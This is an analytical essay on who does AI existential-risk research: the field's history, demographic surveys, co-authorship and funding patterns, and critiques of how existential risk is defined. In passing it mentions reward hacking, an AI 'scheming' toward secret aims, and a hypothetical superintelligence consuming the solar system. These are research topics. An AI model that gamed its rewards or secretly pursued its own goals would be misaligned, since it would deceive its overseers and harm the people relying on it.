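# Whose expertise shapes AI risk research: the field's makeup and the case for postcolonial scholarship

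## The AI risk field and what its critics claim

Researchers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence study how AI systems might cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. A few philosophers and programmers began the work around 2000. Today AI companies employ people to do it, several governments run institutes for it, and a United Nations panel reports on it. Critics, including some in the field, object that the researchers are few, alike and closely connected, and that this has narrowed what they count as a risk.

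Some critics also want scholars from marginalised communities to help set the research agenda. They often mean communities in the Global South, which comprises the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, most of them former colonies. These critics also want the field to draw on postcolonial scholarship and decolonial thought. Postcolonial scholarship is the study of how colonial rule shaped, and still shapes, knowledge, culture and power. Decolonial thought is a related tradition, largely Latin American in origin, whose proponents seek to undo the hierarchies that colonialism left in place.

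### From philosophy papers to government institutes

Scientists first paid serious attention to the risk of a global catastrophe after the Second World War, chiefly because of nuclear weapons. The field that now studies such dangers together is much younger. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date it to a single paper of 2002 by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. (Torres is also a prominent critic of the field, so their account is not a neutral one, though the dates and definitions are easy to check.)

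Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if civilisation stalled for good. The definition excludes even a conventional world war, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity could recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. His list of existential risks included a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. In his example, the machine is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in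 the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Beard and Torres trace the view that extinction matters far more than other disasters to two commitments in Bostrom's early work. He reasoned as a total utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one that most increases total well-being, so creating happy people counts as well as helping those already alive. He was also a transhumanist, who hoped that technology would carry people beyond their biological limits. In a 2003 paper he estimated how many lives might be at stake. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, holds 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, there could be 10²³ people a century. If our descendants turned planets into computers and ran minds on them, the figure might be 10³⁸.

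Expected value theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Lowering the chance of losing that future by one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) would then be worth 10²⁰ lives a century, which would outweigh any present-day problem. This conclusion depends on premises that many philosophers reject. Jan Narveson, for example, held that utilitarians should want to make people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people.

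Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, took up the subject in the years after 2009. Its members had begun with global poverty. They compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and many of them arrived at longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. (Strong longtermism makes it the overriding one.) According to Beard and Torres, AI did well in that comparison because effective altruists thought their money and effort would go further there than in nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Many longtermists do now rank AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes.

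University centres multiplied over the same period. Bostrom had set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, both with help from effective altruists. Outside the universities, Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Beard and Torres date its founding to 2005. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long critical article in the online AI publication Transformer, puts it about five years earlier.

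The field turned from philosophy to engineering with a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five technical problems for researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that list as the start of the technical agenda. One of the problems was reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. The field grew slowly at first. When *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* appeared in 2020, its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. A year later the field still had no independent conference, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

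The field then grew fast. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) dates its move into the mainstream to 2022 and attributes part of that move to money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose grant fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. Much of the research had left the universities by then. Transformer describes its shift to companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, which had the models and the computing power, and to non-profits that could move faster than an academic department.

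Britain then held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Seventy-five experts now oversee an International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN and the European Union, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Kwan Yee Ng, one of the report's writers. The 2026 edition covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, as the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. It also puts the rate of AI use below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

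### Safety and ethics

Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. Broadly, it is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many critics use the term more narrowly, for work on misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Much of it counts as AI safety under the broad definition, but under the narrow one the two are separate fields that often compete for attention and money.

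Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad definition. They find that AI safety researchers often say they accept it but talk and act as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. They think the field's boundary has practical effects because it helps determine who collaborates with whom, which research people take seriously, and whom politicians treat as an expert. Speaking at the time of the British summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris used the broad definition, naming threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, called her definition carefully worded.

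Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways researchers on the two sides relate to each other: open confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in which each side keeps to its own area, and what they call critical bridging. They favour bridging, with a focus on problems that concern both sides.

### Two early statements of the complaint

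In March 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, ran a series of profiles called *Women for the Future*. It profiled Carla Zoe Cremer, who later wrote a critique of existential risk studies with Luke Kemp, and Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. Png had come into the field through effective altruism and had belonged to an existential risk student group at the Future of Humanity Institute. In her profile, *Marie-Therese Png*, she called AI safety an incredibly consequential field. But its members were asking what course civilisation should take, and she thought it might be a problem for "such a small and unrepresentative community" to answer that question.

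One of Png's reasons was that shared assumptions lead to blind spots. Another was that talk of "beneficial" AI and of aligning AI with human values doesn't specify who benefits or whose values are meant. It also seemed to her that discussions of existential risk overlooked disasters and genocides under way in the Global South, though these were directly relevant. She told women and people of colour that if they stayed away, their concerns might be nobody's main focus. These points take up a few paragraphs of an interview that is mostly career advice. Png gave no membership figures and no example of a conclusion the field had got wrong, so her profile is an insider's testimony that needs supporting evidence. She also said the community was willing to change its mind.

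The better-known statement is "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial published in *Science* in July 2023. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote it with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they argued against a narrowly technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the social systems around it. The summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) adds that technical work cannot settle how companies should answer for what they build, and that the values of a diverse range of stakeholders should be considered.

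Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that November, where AI safety researchers met fairness and accountability researchers (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). An account from a co-host, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety, but leaves open what role they should play.

Png's demands partly overlap with those Lazar and Nelson made in *Science*. Png wanted different people and different assumptions, while Lazar and Nelson wanted companies to be accountable for what they do and called for sociotechnical work, a far wider category than postcolonial scholarship.

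### Four claims in one complaint

Critics tend to present the complaint as one argument. It holds at least four claims:

1. The descriptive claim: the people who do AI risk research are alike in background, training and outlook.
2. The epistemic claim: the makeup of the field distorts its conclusions.
3. The political claim: people whom AI affects have a right to a say in decisions about it.
4. The substantive claim: postcolonial scholarship in particular holds knowledge that the field lacks.

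Any of these can be true while the other three are false. Invented cases show this best, since real ones are mixed.

One test of the descriptive claim is a hypothetical group of ten mathematicians, all men and all students of one professor, who prove a theorem about neural networks and check the proof by computer. Despite the group's uniformity, the theorem holds. It doesn't commit anyone to anything, and a historian of empire could not improve it.

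The epistemic claim is harder to isolate because critics often word it as "homogeneity distorts the findings", which already includes the descriptive claim that the field is homogeneous. But a field's makeup can cause error even when its researchers have different backgrounds. Suppose they come from forty countries and a dozen disciplines but all depend on one funder that prefers alarming results. Their findings will lean towards alarm. The remedy is a second funder rather than a new body of theory, and if nobody bases a decision on the work, nobody outside the field has grounds to demand a say in it.

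Transformer's article is close to this case. It describes funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings and are often friends or partners, and it warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It cites a paper on "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing aims of its own). The researchers who wrote it fear a repeat of the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into their animals' behavior. None of this depends on postcolonial thought. Transformer also grants that insularity is efficient, since people who know each other need less vetting and work faster. The remedy doesn't have to be new members, either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers document their claims and publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. That could catch errors of reasoning, but it seems less likely to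 turn up a question that nobody in the field thought to ask.

To illustrate the political claim, suppose that engineers of every background correctly calculate how likely a dam is to fail. The families who live below it still have a right to be heard on whether anyone should build it, even if they know no hydrology and no scholar of colonialism could improve the calculation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) raises an objection of this kind to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which dangers would oblige them to act. It objects that companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting communities. More varied hiring would not answer that objection, because a researcher from Nairobi who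 joins a company in San Francisco has no mandate from anyone in Kenya.

The substantive claim can also hold without the others. A varied group of scholars might study how institutions escape the control of the people who set them up, without having read what historians of colonialism know about trading companies that came to govern whole territories. This scholarship could fill a gap in the group's knowledge, even if the group's conclusions follow from the cases it examined and its makeup did not bias them. The gap would exist even if no policy depended on the work and nobody had lost a say in any decision.

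In practice, evidence for one claim is often used to support another. A count of researchers' nationalities bears on the descriptive claim about the field's makeup, but it does not show that any of the field's conclusions are wrong. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres described its science as "drawn from every region", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. Yet Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, warned that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. So a panel with members from many regions considered more subjects without dropping catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence about how variety affects judgement, because a UN panel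 would probably cover many subjects whoever sat on it, and one co-chair's warning need not reflect what members from other regions think.

The case for postcolonial scholarship depends most on the substantive claim, and the other three claims cannot replace it. If the field is too uniform, economists from Lagos or engineers from Jakarta would make it less so, even if they had never read a postcolonial theorist. If the people AI affects deserve a say, they deserve it regardless of what they have read. To show that postcolonial scholarship in particular belongs in AI risk research, a critic has to name something in it that researchers do not already know and that would change what they study.

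## Who works on AI risk, and how the field recruits and funds them

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI risk, so the claim that they are alike in background, training and outlook rests on partial counts. The largest is a survey of effective altruists, many of whom do not work on AI. A much smaller survey covers alignment researchers. A study of co-authorship covers thousands of authors but has no data on where they come from. These sources cover different populations, so a figure from one may not hold for another.

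### What the surveys counted

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, surveys the movement every year or two. The latest survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Men made up 68.8 per cent and women 26.3 per cent. Three-quarters were white and about a tenth Asian, and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the political left and 4.5 per cent on the right.

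Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the rest of Europe. Canada and Australia together account for nearly half of the remaining 20 per cent. In reply to a reader's question, the survey's team put all low- and middle-income countries at about 7 per cent of the sample, or roughly 145 people, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. These figures record where people live now, so someone who grew up in Lagos and works in London is counted under Britain. A third of the respondents in Britain came from another country.

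No one can check how well the sample represents the movement, because the movement's true makeup is unknown. Rethink Priorities suspects that less involved people are less likely to respond to the survey. About 40 per cent fewer people took part than in 2022, so small changes, such as the fall in the share of women from 29.3 per cent, are hard to interpret.

A bigger problem here is that the survey samples effective altruists, who work on many causes, rather than people who work on AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, for each cause listed, at least half the respondents thought it deserved significant resources or more. The survey gives an animal welfare campaigner the same weight as an engineer who tests AI models, and it probably leaves out AI risk researchers who dislike effective altruism.

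AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers a group closer to the one critics have in mind. The company, which also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, compared with two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The sample included senior people, with 18 per cent saying they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

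AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where this community meets, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. The survey will have missed researchers who don't read those sites, probably including many in university departments and in China. Recruiting through a community's own forums tends to make a field look more closed than it is. AE Studio also reports that men and women disagreed about the aims of alignment research, including whether it needs an engineering background, but men outnumbered women nine to one among respondents, so that comparison rests on about a dozen women.

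The two survey teams disagreed about what effective altruists think, which shows how much survey results depend on who answers. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism and rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a member of the Rethink Priorities team objected that its larger samples showed a divided movement. In those samples, the most engaged members, including more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations, put AI risk and biosecurity first. If that is right, averages for the whole movement poorly describe the opinions and membership of its AI wing.

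### Is AI research any different?

Because AI risk research hires from computer science, it will inherit that field's imbalances. *A Data Story*, a website that compiles figures from UNESCO, Stanford's AI Index and other sources, puts women at 12 per cent of AI researchers, 16 per cent of AI faculty and 22 per cent of the wider category of "AI talent". The ratio in AE Studio's survey implies that women make up about 10 per cent of alignment researchers. Both alignment research and AI research in general are overwhelmingly male, but the survey cannot show whether their shares of women differ. Even a random sample of 125 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

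This weakens the charge that AI risk research is unusual in this respect. The worry about blind spots remains, because shared assumptions could mislead people just as badly if they picked them up in a computer science degree. It also means that hiring more openly from computer science departments would do little to change the ratio of men to women, since the ratio there is much the same.

China is one of the two largest producers of AI research, yet it accounts for only part of that 7 per cent in the effective altruism survey. The movement, which provided many of AI safety's early recruits, was thus more Western than AI research as a whole. The survey would miss a safety researcher in Beijing with no ties to effective altruism, so the gap may be narrower across the whole safety field. Ethnicity is even harder to compare because the survey's default categories came mainly from the United States,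 and Elsey and Moss warn that they may not translate well to other countries.

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers can also be alike because they work only with people who share their concerns, a similarity that no demographic survey would detect. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked for this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in December 2025. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about AI safety or ethics.

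Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as "pure" safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, based on the papers they had written. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. It included 4,564 authors, after excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection.

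Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers the figure for each group but counts only once in the total.

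The following calculations, which are not in the paper, use these percentages to compare the number of links of each kind. If 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links stay within safety, there are 73.5 ÷ 26.5, or about 2.77, safety–safety links for every link between safety and ethics. For ethics the ratio is 68.2 ÷ 31.8, or about 2.14. One link in every 5.92 therefore connects the two groups. Safety authors also account for about 55 per cent of all link ends, so random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51 per cent, of links within a group.

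| Link between | Per 100 links, from the published percentages | Per 100 links, if authors paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 47 | 31 |
| Two ethics authors | 36 | 20 |
| A safety author and an ethics author | 17 | 49 |

Links across the divide are therefore about a third as common as chance would produce, so the separation is real. But Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out links to mixed authors, who have published on both subjects and make up 51 per cent of the network. The two group percentages reproduce the overall 83.1 per cent exactly, which leaves no room for those links. The claim that over four in five collaborations stay within one camp holds only for the half of the network that has never published on both subjects.

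The paper's abstract also misstates its other headline figure. It attributes more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the results table gives the figure for authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of those paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting everyone else in the network, rather than from the divide between the two subjects.

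Their figures on distance are better evidence about insularity. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. For pairs with one researcher from each group, the figure is 16.9 per cent, against the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. An ethics researcher is thus slightly closer, on average, to people in safety than to other people in ethics. Safety researchers are more closely connected to each other, which fits what critics say about them.

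None of this concerns demographics. A safety paper by one researcher in Nairobi and another at Stanford counts as a link within one group. The categories are also loose. The ethics keywords include "copyright", and the safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "testing", so many of the safety authors may have no interest in human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the two camps are stereotypes, and that they overlap, disagree internally and leave out many views. A study that starts with two lists of keywords will find two camps partly because of that choice.

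### Money

In their paper on the field's "epistemic culture", Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The people who draw newcomers in also teach them which questions matter and how to recognise a good answer. If so, recruits from many countries could still end up thinking alike.

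Funding is one way this could happen. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits in the field turned to private donors, very often ones with ties to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Transformer, an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on "navigating transformative AI". Losing Sam Bankman-Fried's grants presumably made the field more dependent on Coefficient.

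The same circle of donors funds much of the training, including the programmes MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and ARENA. Staff also move around within this circle. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from the AI companies, the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy, the careers service 80,000 Hours and Coefficient.

It is harder to establish whether this steers research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside a model) "misguided". He blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His organisation has its own research priorities, so he is not a neutral judge. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods, a claim that is more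 specific and easier to check. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so not everyone has followed funders' enthusiasm for it.

Some evidence also suggests that philanthropy matters less than critics suppose. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 and labelled 2,328 as AI safety. About 5 per cent of these (120) acknowledged Open Philanthropy, by far the most of any private donor; the next had 10. Roughly three-quarters had no detectable tie to any of the safety organisations or donors checked. Philanthropy's true share is probably higher, because acknowledgements understate funding and conference papers omit much of what the non-profits produce.

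Companies are the field's other main funder. A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer not to name him, said policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Such review could also narrow the field's conclusions, but it has little to do with effective altruism or researchers' ethnicity.

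### Ways in

Many people enter the field through a university. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a three-week mentoring scheme for students who lead effective altruism groups, held retreats and internships for them, and set up a separate organisation to support AI safety groups. The movement has put more effort into recruiting at highly ranked universities, which probably explains part of its elite profile. Organisers chose this focus, and recruiting elsewhere could make the profile less elite.

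The 2024 survey also asked people what had drawn them in. Non-white respondents were more likely than white ones to credit open online sources such as 80,000 Hours (65 against 58.4 per cent), the Effective Altruism Forum (25.4 against 16.1) and virtual courses (12 against 5.8). That fits the idea that recruiting through friends reproduces a group's makeup while open channels widen it. The results for women fit less well. Women were more likely than men to say that personal contacts had been important (52.2 against 43.3 per cent), so a field that stopped recruiting through friends might end up with fewer women.

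The next step is a fellowship such as MATS, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer describes its admission rate as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Mentors must therefore turn away plenty of capable people, and their own sense of what a promising researcher looks like will decide many cases. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x risk*, a reader picked out the claim that the field is short of talent rather than money. The shortage described there is of experienced people who can found and run organisations, so it can exist even while fellowships reject most applicants. The same reader quoted the opinion that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". If that's correct, they supply junior staff to existing employers and do less to create new places where people could work on something different.

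Living in the right city helps people enter the field. Most respondents to the effective altruism survey live outside the main hubs, and even London had only 6.7 per cent of them. But the most committed respondents are more concentrated there. In Oxford 72 per cent of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, and in Washington and London about half did, compared with 24 per cent across the United States. So the people who run the movement are more likely than its other members to live near one another.

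Researchers in most disciplines can reach people they don't know through journals, but much AI safety work appears first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. Their answers included that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write academic papers.

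Researchers who post their work on forums instead of submitting it for peer review have some good reasons. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models change so quickly, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. A forum post can draw detailed criticism within days, but only from people who already read the forum. A historian or a lawyer in Accra who could spot a false premise in the post is unlikely to see it.

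There are few detailed accounts of what happens to newcomers. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the magazine Transformer in April 2026, argued that the field needs ordinary people from outside its subculture. It cited a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named "being too insular" as one of the community's biggest mistakes. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told the magazine that no solution could benefit him if people like him had no voice in it. Below the article, unnamed readers described their own attempts to join. One wrote that people who don't accept "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another described outsiders who take the courses, volunteer and get hired, but whose colleagues still treat them as intellectually inferior.

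No one can verify anonymous comments, and people with grievances are the most likely to leave them. But these comments suggest that some dissenters feel uncomfortable, which the surveys don't measure. The first reader blamed a difference of opinion and did not mention race, sex or nationality. Even if a group's recruits were demographically diverse, making dissenters uncomfortable would lose it the variety of opinion that matters most for its conclusions.

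### Growing out of it

Defenders of the field can reply that every young discipline starts this way. Without departments, degrees or journals, the founders can recruit only people they know or people who seek them out. Transformer itself makes a version of this point, arguing that close ties among people in AI safety are no surprise because they worked almost alone for close to a decade, and that academics also marry one another and guard their territory.

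This convincingly explains how the field became so closely knit, but it gets weaker every year as a defence of the present arrangement. The field is now about 25 years old, it has money, and governments consult its members. The important question now is whether it has become easier to enter.

Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that 25 per cent more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025 than in 2024. Some fellowships now specifically seek applicants from under-represented groups. People who joined effective altruism recently are more likely to be women, and less likely to be white, than those who joined early on. That may mean recruitment has improved, but it could also mean that women and non-white people have always joined at this rate and left sooner than others.

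The biggest change is at the machine-learning conferences, where AI safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a detectable tie to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The older community publishes far more than it did, but most of the growth has come from people outside it, who don't need a grant from Coefficient or an invitation to the Alignment Forum to do the work. These newcomers are still machine-learning researchers, with the training and the shortage of women typical of that field. The conferences have opened AI safety to far more computer scientists but have done little to bring in people from history, law or anthropology.

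## The argument that a narrow group has defined existential risk

The computer scientists who have recently taken up AI safety joined a field that had already defined its main term, existential risk. Bostrom defined it in 2002 and revised the definition in 2013, and his Oxford colleagues Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt later proposed their own versions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that these definitions contain the moral views of a small group, which most people do not share. Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published a revised version in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

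### Three beliefs behind the definition

Cremer and Kemp call the founders' outlook the techno-utopian approach and see it as a mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On this view, if most of the well-being that could ever exist lies in a posthuman future, losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody alive today. Preventing that loss would then come before almost everything else and might justify exceptional measures.

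They present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real authors match only in part, much as capitalist countries have different economies. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the description hard to refute, because an author who rejects transhumanism can still count as techno-utopian by holding the other two beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach dominates is mainly a reading of the field's best-known books, supported by citation counts. By May 2021 Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24, a ratio of about 44 to one. But that paper came out in 2018 and had much less time to be cited. Dividing by the years each paper had been in print reduces the ratio to about five to one. Researchers also cite work they disagree with, as Cremer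 and Kemp do throughout their paper.

### How a peaceful future becomes a catastrophe

In 2013 Bostrom kept extinction and lost potential as the two parts of his definition, but specified that the potential was for "desirable future development". He tied this potential to technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. He described four ways humanity could fail to achieve this potential: it could die out before reaching maturity, permanently stall or collapse on the way, reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach maturity and then ruin it.

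Cremer and Kemp consider a society that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Nothing terrible happens to anyone, but because the society has permanently stalled, Bostrom's definition puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everybody.

They add that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. That goes too far, because a category can include things that differ greatly in badness, as "crime" includes both shoplifting and murder. The outcomes are nearly equivalent only if one also counts lives as a total utilitarian does. If ten billion people live in each century, a billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's figure for simulated minds is 10³⁸ a century, so the billion years would contain one part in 10²¹ of the lives in a single such century. A total utilitarian who accepts these figures therefore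 has almost as much reason to dread the billion peaceful years as the war. Someone who counts differently, or who doubts that a simulated mind can be happy, has no such reason.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves it to later generations to say what that potential is. He wants humanity to reduce the risks to a safe level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp think this is circular, because nobody can tell whether the threats to our potential are low until somebody has said what that potential is. They also doubt that Ord is as neutral as he means to be. He ends the book with a vision of settling space, and he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, though people who care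 most about freedom or equality might disagree.

Cremer and Kemp themselves offer a partial answer. They accept that people can agree to prevent extinction, for example by an asteroid strike, without agreeing on which future is best, because extinction would close off nearly every future that anyone might want. The disagreement is about outcomes short of extinction, which some people may consider dystopian and others good. They therefore want researchers to separate estimating how likely a catastrophe is from arguing about why extinction would be bad or what sort of society is worth having.

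For AI, the choice of definition matters less than this dispute might suggest, because an AI system killing everyone would be an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. They differ on whether to count futures that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship that keeps power with the help of AI, or a world that decides never to build very powerful systems. The choice also affects how to read the field's risk estimates. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes futures with survivors, though journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

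### Who shares these values?

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that the techno-utopian outlook is rare. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists, so they must be fewer still. The other, from 2007, collected 760 replies from members of the World Transhumanist Association. Ninety per cent of the respondents were men, and their median age was between 30 and 33.

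Neither survey sampled people who work on AI risk. One covered philosophers in general, who are so divided on moral theory that almost any theory would be a minority view. The other covered members of a transhumanist club almost twenty years ago, most of whom presumably never did research on catastrophic risk. Their sex and age don't show how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows. AE Studio found nearly nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, which is better evidence that the field is uniform but doesn't show which moral theories its members hold. The missing evidence is a survey that asks AI risk researchers whether they hold the three beliefs.

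A little anecdotal evidence counts against the charge. In a discussion of the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who had worked on extinction risk for five or six years welcomed it but was surprised by how it described the field. The researcher had come from patient safety and public health, had never been drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism, and thought of extinction as the limiting case of ordinary risk.

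Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a moral view isn't false just because it is unrepresentative. They argue instead that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous for a whole field to rely on one that few people hold. Two replies on the forum addressed this argument directly.

One came from a reader who recommends grants and thought that many worldviews lead to the same priorities. The reader imagined a person who has no interest in posthumans, wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives future generations only 1 per cent of the weight of the present one. The reader wrote that this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

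With lifespans of 80 years there would be 1,250 generations, or 10¹³ people. If each counts for 1 per cent as much as a person alive today, together they count for as much as 100 billion living people, about twelve times the present population. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, someone who weighs future people this way would want to prevent it for the sake of the living alone, and future people would strengthen the reason. But at a chance of one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight of today's lives plus the equivalent of a hundred more, and that person might sensibly spend the money on malaria instead. A techno-utopian who expects 10³⁸ lives a century would still spend it on preventing extinction. People with the moderate and extreme views would therefore act alike when the danger is large, but differently when it is tiny or when preventing it means harming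 people now. The grant recommender similarly conceded that the case for research on extinction is many orders of magnitude weaker without strong longtermism.

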